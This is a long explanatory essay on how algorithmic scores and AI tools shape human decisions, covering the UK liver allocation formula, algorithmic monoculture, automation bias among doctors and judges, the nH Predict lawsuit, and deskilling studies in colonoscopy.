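When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver still goes to the centre in whose zone the donor died, and clinicians there choose the patient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail, so a surgeon may want to match them to patients with particular care. In 2024–25 they came from 438 of the 1,050 people who donated a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Their share is likely to grow. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows that, across all organs, the number of donors of this kind rose from 612 in 2021/22 to 793 in 2025/26, while the number of donors after brain death fell from 785 to 636.

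Centres can also refuse an offer. A centre has 45 minutes to respond, and it can accept a named offer only for the patient named. The typical donor's liver went through two named offers, and some went through as many as 18. In seven and a half years, 69 patients had 11 or more offers each, and one had 34. A centre may have good reasons to refuse, such as a fatty liver or a patient with an infection that week. But two centres with different attitudes to risk can give patients with identical scores quite different chances of a transplant.

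Of the 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the UK in those seven and a half years, just over a third (about 2,400) followed a named offer to someone ranked by the score. The country has a single formula, but clinicians and other rules decide most transplants.

### The same mistake for everyone

The age tilt shows that a formula can reduce noise (scatter between decisions) without removing bias (error in one direction). Under the old system, one centre might have been too slow to help younger patients and another too slow to help older ones. A single formula ends that disagreement, but an error in how it assesses people in their forties would affect them in all seven centres.

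The number of mistakes need not rise for this to matter. Suppose 100,000 people who deserve a yes each ask five deciders, and every decider wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the deciders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse the same person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same rule, whoever fails once fails every time, so the chance is one in ten. In both cases the deciders make 50,000 wrongful refusals. With independent deciders, about 41,000 people get at least one refusal, but only one person, on average, gets nothing else. With the shared rule, 10,000 people are shut out completely and the other 90,000 never notice a problem.

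Human deciders are rarely so independent. They train at the same universities, read the same guidelines and share many prejudices. A doctor giving a second opinion has often read the first doctor's notes. Suppose 5% of the applicants have a trait that puts off every decider, such as an accent or an old psychiatric diagnosis, and the rest of each decider's mistakes are independent. Each decider still refuses 10%, but now all five refuse about 5,000 people, rather than just one person. Although half of each decider's mistakes are still independent, having several deciders now gives almost no protection to the people who need it most.

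Having independent decision-makers also doesn't help someone who gets only one decision. A defendant cannot ask five judges for bail and keep the best answer. Liver patients had little more choice before 2018, because each belonged to one centre, where the same team decided each time a liver arrived whether they would get it. The national formula mainly removed differences in how teams judged similar patients. Before it, a 45-year-old in one city might have had a team that worried about people of that age, while a 45-year-old elsewhere did not.

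In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study, and Manish Raghavan examined how sharing an algorithm affects the deciders themselves. The word monoculture comes from farming, where a disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same variety of crop. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates. Each can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that both firms can prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate, yet hire worse employees overall than if both had used people.

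A more accurate ranking can lead to worse hiring when every firm uses it. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 8 and 2 to either firm. An algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last 10% of the time, and a human evaluator does so 20% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the best candidate goes unhired whenever it makes that mistake. The pair they hire is then worth 10 instead of 18, which brings the average to 17.2. If the firms use separate human evaluators, the best candidate goes unhired only when both evaluators make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time, so the average is 17.68.

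This result depends on the error rates. If the algorithm made the mistake only 3% of the time, it would do better than the independent evaluators. The result also depends on the kind of mistake, because independent evaluators give a second chance to bad candidates as well as overlooked ones. A hospital choosing between similar tools would need to know how much more accurate the shared one is, and whether its errors mostly exclude people or include them.

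Different products may not be very independent either if their makers train them on similar data. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues tested competing commercial systems for recognising speech, images and text. For some people, every system on the market failed, and this happened more often than it would have if the systems had failed independently.

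### When does an arbitrary rule become unfair?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule becomes morally wrong when it systematically excludes people. Suppose an employer rejects everyone whose surname begins with K. They argue that the rule's arbitrariness alone does not wrong those applicants, who can apply elsewhere. But if every employer buys software with the same rule, those people cannot find work at all, and nobody can give them a reason. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such systems so that the same people are not rejected every time.

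Their argument fits private employers better than public bodies. A court or a health service arguably owes each person a reason even if it makes only one decision, so an arbitrary bail ruling is wrong no matter how many other judges would have ruled differently. Still, scale makes arbitrariness worse. The liver scheme scored patients who joined in 2019 as though they had joined in 2006, and it did so across the whole country for more than four years, whereas one clinic doing the same would have affected only its own patients.

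Randomness is also easier to accept for some decisions than for others. The liver scheme already uses it when reserving one liver in ten for the less common liver problems. A weighted lottery on the main list would give people like Tom an occasional chance, but some of those livers would otherwise have gone to people like Ruth, who would probably die within the year without a transplant. If M1's prediction for her is right, that is a serious loss. The case for a lottery is strongest when two patients' scores differ by less than the models can reliably detect, which must be very common in a ranking that separates patients by fractions of a second.

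### Predicting the wrong thing

Some shared errors come from what the designers chose for the algorithm to predict. The best-known example in medicine is the American software that recommends patients for extra care. Its maker described the output as one data element among many. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the software in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). It was meant to find people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

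A program that used predicted cost as a substitute for illness would underestimate how ill Black patients were, even if it predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. Sick people usually cost more, but American hospitals spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally ill patients had been equally likely to be selected, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

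Checking only whether the cost predictions were accurate would not have revealed the error. Comparing hospitals would not have helped either, because they all used cost as a substitute for health. The researchers found the error only because they also had data on the patients' actual health. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

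The liver score has a similar weakness. Its designers wanted to know how much life a transplant would add, but they measured only the gain within the first five years. That figure is close to the full gain for a patient in their sixties but far short of it for a 30-year-old. Some people would still defend the five-year limit on its merits, because counting whole lifetimes would push older patients towards the back of the queue, where many would die. Nobody seriously defends treating lower spending on Black patients as a sign of better health, so it was much easier to agree on the American error.

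### Justice for one person

Even a formula with the right aim and accurate predictions treats each person as a member of a group. Reuben Binns discusses the objection that this violates what he calls individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Individual justice requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. More data cannot fully satisfy this ideal, because a formula with 100 inputs still generalises from past patients who resembled the new one in those 100 ways. If individual justice matters, a person has to be involved. Binns also recognises that this ideal can conflict with consistency, because a person who responds to what is unique in each case will be hard to predict.

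The ideal fits sentencing well, because a judge can show mercy to one offender without taking anything from another. It is much harder to apply to allocating livers. A doctor who argues for a young mother in her clinic may be right about her, but the liver would otherwise have gone to someone whose circumstances the doctor doesn't know. A rule protects that other patient, and it can also protect patients whose doctors are less persuasive or whose stories are less appealing.

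An appeals panel can consider individual cases without leaving each one to the patient's own doctor. The liver scheme has one, but it considers only whether patients who fall outside the normal criteria may join the list. All seven centres except the one making the appeal can vote, and four votes are enough to approve it. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Approval does not automatically raise a patient's priority, so someone already on the list with a low score has no equivalent way to appeal.

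The recent review recommended creating an appeals panel, and PSC Support wants one immediately. The charity also backs a tool that would let people calculate their own scores. Without such a tool, patients would have little idea what to appeal against. If the new panel were as generous as the existing one, its decisions would affect other patients more. Letting one more person join the list has a small effect on everyone else, but moving someone to the top directly deprives another patient of the next liver.

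### Is one shared error easier to fix?

Supporters of formulas have a good reply to much of this. If seven teams each have their own bias, someone must find and correct all seven, and clinicians may not admit their biases or may slip back into them. A formula's error needs correcting only once, and it is easier to find because anyone with the formula can change a patient's age and see how the score changes. The Edinburgh exercise was similar, and nobody could have run it on the judgement of the clinicians who chose patients before 2018.

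NHS Blood and Transplant did fix some errors in the liver scheme quickly. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver software, affecting which patients appeared on the list of named offers. The organisation removed the change eight days later.

The models themselves took far longer to change:

| Date | What happened |
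|---|---|
| March 2018 | The scheme starts, with models based on data from 2006–2012 |
| November 2019 | Advisers agree to set up a group to examine updating the models |
| October 2022 | Updated models take effect |
| May 2023 | NHS Blood and Transplant stops counting whether a patient without cancer is in hospital |
| March 2025 | A full review asks patients for their views |
| September 2025 | The draft review recommends no longer using age as an unadjusted factor |
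| December 2025 | The review is complete and work on putting it into practice begins |

The 2022 update came four and a half years after the launch and nearly three years after the advisers agreed to look into it. The group ran 14 simulations and used patient data up to 2016. It also replaced the waiting-list model's basic survival curve, which had little real data behind it after the second year, with one it judged clinically realistic. Age stayed in the formula. Among patients who joined the list in 2022–24, most of them after the update, those over 60 were 22 percentage points more likely than those in their forties to get a transplant within a year. The gap had been 23 points in 2018–20.

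Patients were also asking for more openness. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of charities called in April 2025 for independent experts to review the calculation and for NHS Blood and Transplant to share it openly. According to the charity's later response, the review acknowledged that some adjustments agreed by advisers had gone unimplemented for more than five years. The charity called this "unacceptable" and asked for computer systems that could keep up with such decisions. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced the move to implementation seven years and nine months after the scheme began. By September 2025 about 7,200 adults had joined the routine list under the scheme.

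So far, the liver scheme supports only half of the reply. People found the error, and the national figures let them measure it. But a central fix also needs a body willing to make it, staff to do the analysis and software that can accept the change. Until all of these are in place, a clinician who can see that the formula is wrong about a patient cannot change the ranking. Under the old system, that clinician could have given the patient the next liver.

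It is also harder to fix a formula when the fix harms some patients. Removing the accidental software change was easy because nobody had wanted it. Lowering the weight on age would move livers from older patients to younger ones, and some of the older patients would die. People have good reason to argue about that before changing the formula, but this hardly justifies taking five years to carry out changes already agreed.

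A shared rule can change quickly once the decision is made, as heart transplants show. British rules used to place children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and children waited five times as long as adults. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for these hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Persuading each heart unit separately would surely have taken longer.

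The charity PSC Support wants transplant centres to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, until a new national system has been shown not to unfairly disadvantage any group. It says centres have used these livers, which it calls "a lifeline", to help patients whom the national score disadvantages.

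## Do people still decide once a tool has made a recommendation?

Unlike the formula that ranks liver patients, most tools in courts and hospitals leave the final decision to a person. A judge can release a defendant rated as high risk, and a doctor can reject the software's diagnosis. But if people hardly ever use that power, the tool's recommendation is in practice the decision.

### Why agreeing is easier

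The tool's output usually comes first, so anchoring keeps people close to it, as it did the prosecutors in Shanghai.

Accepting a recommendation is also quicker than rejecting it. Suppose a judge with 60 cases a day needs one minute to accept a recommendation and six minutes to reject it and give reasons. Rejecting ten recommendations adds 50 minutes to the day. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. One said that when he had just run into court unprepared, he would open the file and jump to the score, thinking "I don't have time to go through all the file". Parasuraman and Manzey found the same tendency in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their review showed that people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice when they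 are busy with other tasks.

Judges also risk being blamed for releasing someone. A judge who releases a person against the score's advice may be in the newspaper the next day if that person hurts somebody, but nobody ever finds out if a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release can therefore protect a lenient judge, and Albright thinks this may explain part of the recommendation's effect in Kentucky.

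A recommendation to detain can offer the same protection. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges who were up for election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly after the vote. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so following more of these recommendations seems to have benefited the judges more than the public.

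### What doctors do with wrong advice

When a tool is right, a doctor who trusts it blindly looks the same as one who checks it carefully. Researchers therefore give doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

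| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures in the middle column include the benefit of a correct suggestion, so the drop is larger than the harm compared with having no tool. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. But the tool's frequent errors should have made them suspicious, and they might trust a more accurate tool even more.

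*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. It found that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own, and that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The second figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

Language models have the same effect. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Every doctor saw ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, but the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The course had taught them to check the model's answers, but evidently that was not enough. A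 tool can cause this harm and still help on average, as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports.

Explanations do not reliably protect doctors from bad advice either. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased program, the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Visual explanations of the program's output did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

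These experiments show what doctors do when a tool fails, but not how often it fails. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a program whose mistakes occurred naturally. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists went from right to wrong when using it in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm, in which the pathologist adopted the program's error.

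That total is reassuring, but it is small mainly because the program was rarely wrong. The 12 harmful cases are 10% of the 120 wrong answers. Some pathologists would have made the same mistakes unaided, so the program must have misled more than 10% of those who would otherwise have been right. A hospital that bought a less accurate program could expect more harm even if its doctors were just as careful.

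Evidence from a real clinic also suggests that doctors do not copy a tool's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report about the patient and others did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart. This test would probably have detected doctors who pasted in the chatbot's assessments, but not a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty.

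### Near-total agreement in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, police officers answer a list of questions in a system called VioGén. The software rates her risk of further violence, and the rating determines how much protection the police offer. Officers can raise the rating if they think it is too low. In 2022 Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported that officers left the rating unchanged in 95% of cases.

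Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi, which combines 43 facts about a prisoner into ratings of risks such as violent reoffending. The ratings feed into decisions about leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, reported in 2021 that staff departed from the algorithm in only 3.2% of cases.

It would be surprising if Catalan prison staff had independently reached the tool's answer in 97 cases out of 100, because people rarely agree with each other that often. Two Houston magistrates, for example, agreed in only about 55% of matched cases.

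But neither figure proves that the staff gave up their judgement. VioGén lets officers raise a rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought the rating too high would still count as agreeing. If most prisoners are plainly low risk, the staff's ratings will mostly match the software's anyway. The staff also supply many of the answers. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer yes to a doubtful question, get a higher rating and then accept it, so the record shows agreement even though the officer's own judgement raised the rating. Esthappan notes that researchers have seen court officers adjust answers in this way to get the score they want.

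If an officer doesn't raise a rating that is too low, a woman can be killed as a result. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, and that the system had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. These figures don't show how accurate the ratings are, because many women who report abuse get a low rating and are not attacked again. They also don't show how many of the officers in those 55 cases had doubts and kept quiet. The 95% figure describes the old version of the system, which Spain replaced in 2025.

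### The dispute over nH Predict

In the United States, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which provide public health cover to older and disabled people. UnitedHealth owns one of these insurers and also naviHealth, a company that reviews whether the plans should keep paying for patients in nursing homes. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. In November 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that the companies used the estimate in place of doctors to cut off cover.

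The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites reports of internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length or risk discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would leave a margin of less than five hours. If the reports are right, such a target could make the estimate strongly influence decisions even if a doctor signed every refusal.

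UnitedHealth Group denies that the nH Predict software makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the software as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve cover but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who review each patient's records and decide. This process doesn't establish how much the software influences decisions. It could have a strong influence if the coordinators' view of the prediction affects which cases they refer, or it could have no influence on the doctors.

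The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Social media posts often repeat the second figure as the software's "90% error rate". On the complaint's figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Patients with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal, so nobody can infer from those 18 how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

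A better-supported figure comes from Senate subcommittee staff, who found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding as a reason to make the company hand over documents. But naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019, the same month it began using nH Predict for these patients. New staff, new training and new targets may have raised the refusal rate as much as the software did.

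No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgement. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about whether it designed the software to replace doctors, but not the source code. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September the court let the companies amend their defence, extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

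### Judges and doctors who disregard the tool

Many decision-makers still rely on their own judgement. The judges Esthappan interviewed used scores when it suited them. One dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score didn't account for. Another judge found scores useful only when they were very high or very low.

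Judges also used scores to defend decisions they had reached on other grounds. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," said one judge, who cited the score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Esthappan concludes that judges more often used scores to justify harsh decisions. They opened hearings by saying that a statistically validated tool guided them. When they disliked the result, they said they were ruling "despite" the score.

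These are judges' own accounts of their behaviour, and the 27 interviewed were fewer than half of the 61 who held such hearings in the four courts. Those who agreed to be interviewed may be unusually thoughtful about scores. But if a judge cites the score only after agreeing with it, court records will make the tool look more influential than it is.

A national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, found that 63% of judges always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. The difference may mean that some judges followed advice they did not believe, but the two questions are too vague to show how many did.

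Kentucky's judges began by following their recommendations before they returned to old habits, but Pennsylvania's judges overwhelmingly ignored their state's new risk tool for sentencing. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) bases this finding on interviews with 23 judges and other officials. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the tool to little more than a prompt to seek further information about some offenders. Counties already had their own customs about when to order reports with such information, and the tool's output did not always reach judges in a useful form. Pruss does not attribute the judges' behaviour to a general distrust of algorithms.

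Doctors often override computer warnings too. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a risky drug, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Karen Nanji and colleagues later examined about 157,000 warnings shown to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode 53%, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. So the doctors were often right to override the warnings, but they also seem to have dismissed many out of habit.

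Doctors can also overlook good advice from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access must have rejected much of the advice it could have given, or never asked for it. GPT-4 is now old, and doctors may have become more willing to believe its successors.

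### Do overrides improve decisions?

Whether deference or resistance is the greater concern depends on whether the person or the tool is right when they disagree. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a bail score. Judges there often overrode the recommendations for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

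A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends may be more cautious rather than worse at predicting risk. The researchers therefore kept each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the 80% with the lowest algorithmic risk scores had been released instead.

As in the New York study, nobody knows how the defendants whom the judge jailed would have behaved. But the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so other judges' decisions can fill the gap. Suppose three judges release different shares of the low-scoring group:

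| | Share of the group released | Share of those released who got into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 85% | 15.0% |
| Judge 2 | 90% | 15.5% |
| Judge 3 | 95% | 16.0% |
| Estimate if a judge released everyone | 100% | 16.5% |

If 19% of the defendants the original judge released got into trouble, that judge did 2.5 points worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. The estimate assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. The results were similar when the researchers extended the trend in other ways, and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests.

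In the real data, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were no more lenient or experienced than their colleagues, and their politics were similar. They overrode the score about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They stood out for their use of facts that the algorithm did not have. When the researchers modelled judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, the better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. Goldberg had found in 1970 that clinicians, too, did worse than models of their own decisions.

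The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, they jailed more low-risk people who had nothing to do with that case. In a survey, they said demographic factors such as race mattered more to them in setting money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

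On these figures, a city that banned overrides would see fewer missed court dates and arrests, but it would lose the contribution of its best judges. The results depend on the tool, since the one in Dane County would generally have done worse than the judge. They also depend on the aim, and the law in the city studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so they could not take mercy into account.

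The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues cite is similarly mixed. One study found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were not justified by how much the patients stood to benefit. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

### Telling deference from agreement

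Acceptance rates for tools' recommendations range from about a third in Malaysia's Borneo courts to 95% or more in Spain. *Judging Risk* reports a rate of 42% for low-risk offenders in Virginia. A high rate cannot show whether people defer to the tool, because they might have reached the same decision without it. If a prison accepted the tool's rating for 97% of prisoners, it could test for deference by hiding the rating from staff in a random sample of cases and checking how often they still reached the same one.

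| | Prison A | Prison B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff match the rating after seeing it | 97% | 97% |
| Staff match the rating when it is hidden | 95% | 70% |

At Prison A, staff and software mostly reach the same answer independently, while the rating changes the outcome for about 27 in every 100 prisoners at Prison B. The Dane County trial tested whether a rating has this kind of effect.

Hiding the rating shows how much it influences decisions, but not whether people would catch its mistakes. To test that, researchers have to alter the advice at random, as in the mammogram experiment. They can do this with old scans, but hardly in a live bail hearing, where a false "high risk" rating might put someone in jail.

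In June 2017 the American immigration agency changed its tool so that it no longer recommended release. If officers had only happened to agree with the tool before, they should have overridden it far more often after the change. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that overrides of its recommendations to detain rose only slightly, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. This looks like deference to the tool, but the new administration also wanted more people in detention, so officers may have been obeying their superiors instead.

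The simplest test is to have people record an opinion before they see the tool's recommendation. A hospital or prison could then count how often staff switch, and later check whether the switches were improvements. This would also reduce anchoring, because the person reads the file before seeing a number. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors can therefore go first and still benefit from the tool. Recording an opinion first does take longer, and some people will defend theirs simply because they have written it down.

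## Does human judgement give way over the years?

A doctor who catches a tool's mistakes today may be unable to after ten years of using it, and experiments on single decisions cannot show this. People could also lose their part in decisions gradually. They could lose the skill to judge unaided, or hospitals and courts could stop employing people to do it. Power could pass from judges and doctors to whoever designs their tools. The public could come to expect something different from a court or hospital, so that few people would mind the loss of human judgement.

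Researchers have measured skill and staffing directly, by counting polyps and cancers. Claims about power and values rest much more on argument.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can now draw a box around anything in the video that looks suspicious.

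*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

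Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that people who are used to a warning look less hard when there isn't one. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less while the software was on.

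But the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their ordinary waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

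The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Trials have found that this kind of software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the doctors had become worse only when working alone, their rate with AI should have been well above the earlier 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Across all examinations, with and without AI, the centres found adenomas in 24.0% of patients after they introduced the software. Either using AI made the doctors worse even when they had its help, or something else lowered detection in all examinations. The second explanation seems more likely.

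The drop was also very uneven. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that could easily be chance. People who do unusually well in one quarter tend to do less well in the next, even without new software. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large falls at the best centres.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds because advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could have missed a change, and because a doctor who had grown careless would probably overlook small growths first.

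### What happened after Norwegian doctors gave the software back

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

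| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The odds ratio was 1.03 for the inexperienced group (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 for the experienced group (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below both ranges. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things.

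Both studies could still be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, a hospital would be most exposed on the day its system broke down, and much less exposed a few months later.

The Norwegian result is also less reassuring about beginners than about experts. On average, about 17 months passed between the beginners' first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

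### Doctors who learn with the software on

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that a lost skill is fairly easy to notice because earlier assessments show the person once had it. A trainee who never acquires the skill has no such record, so the gap would appear only if someone tested the trainee with the software off, which rarely happens. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviewed the randomised trials and found that trainees detect more adenomas while the software is on. None of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

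*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 examinations unaided. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%, the opposite of what critics fear. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer over each inspection, perhaps because frequent alerts in training had taught them to look slowly.

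The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random. If one of the three AI-trained doctors was simply very good, that could account for much of the gap.

Experiments outside medicine are less encouraging. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 problems did better on them than a group without it. When the researchers took the help away for the last three problems, they solved fewer and skipped more than the other group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a similar result in high-school mathematics, where students with unrestricted AI help did better during practice but scored lower afterwards. A version designed to tutor the students avoided most of the harm.

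Whether human judgement weakens probably depends on the kind of help people get. A box on a colonoscopy video shows trainees where to look but leaves them to decide what they are seeing, whereas a chatbot that supplies a finished diagnosis leaves them much less to practise. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the American physician Rachael Bedard writes that AI improves her own work but she worries about her students, who have it before they have mastered the job.

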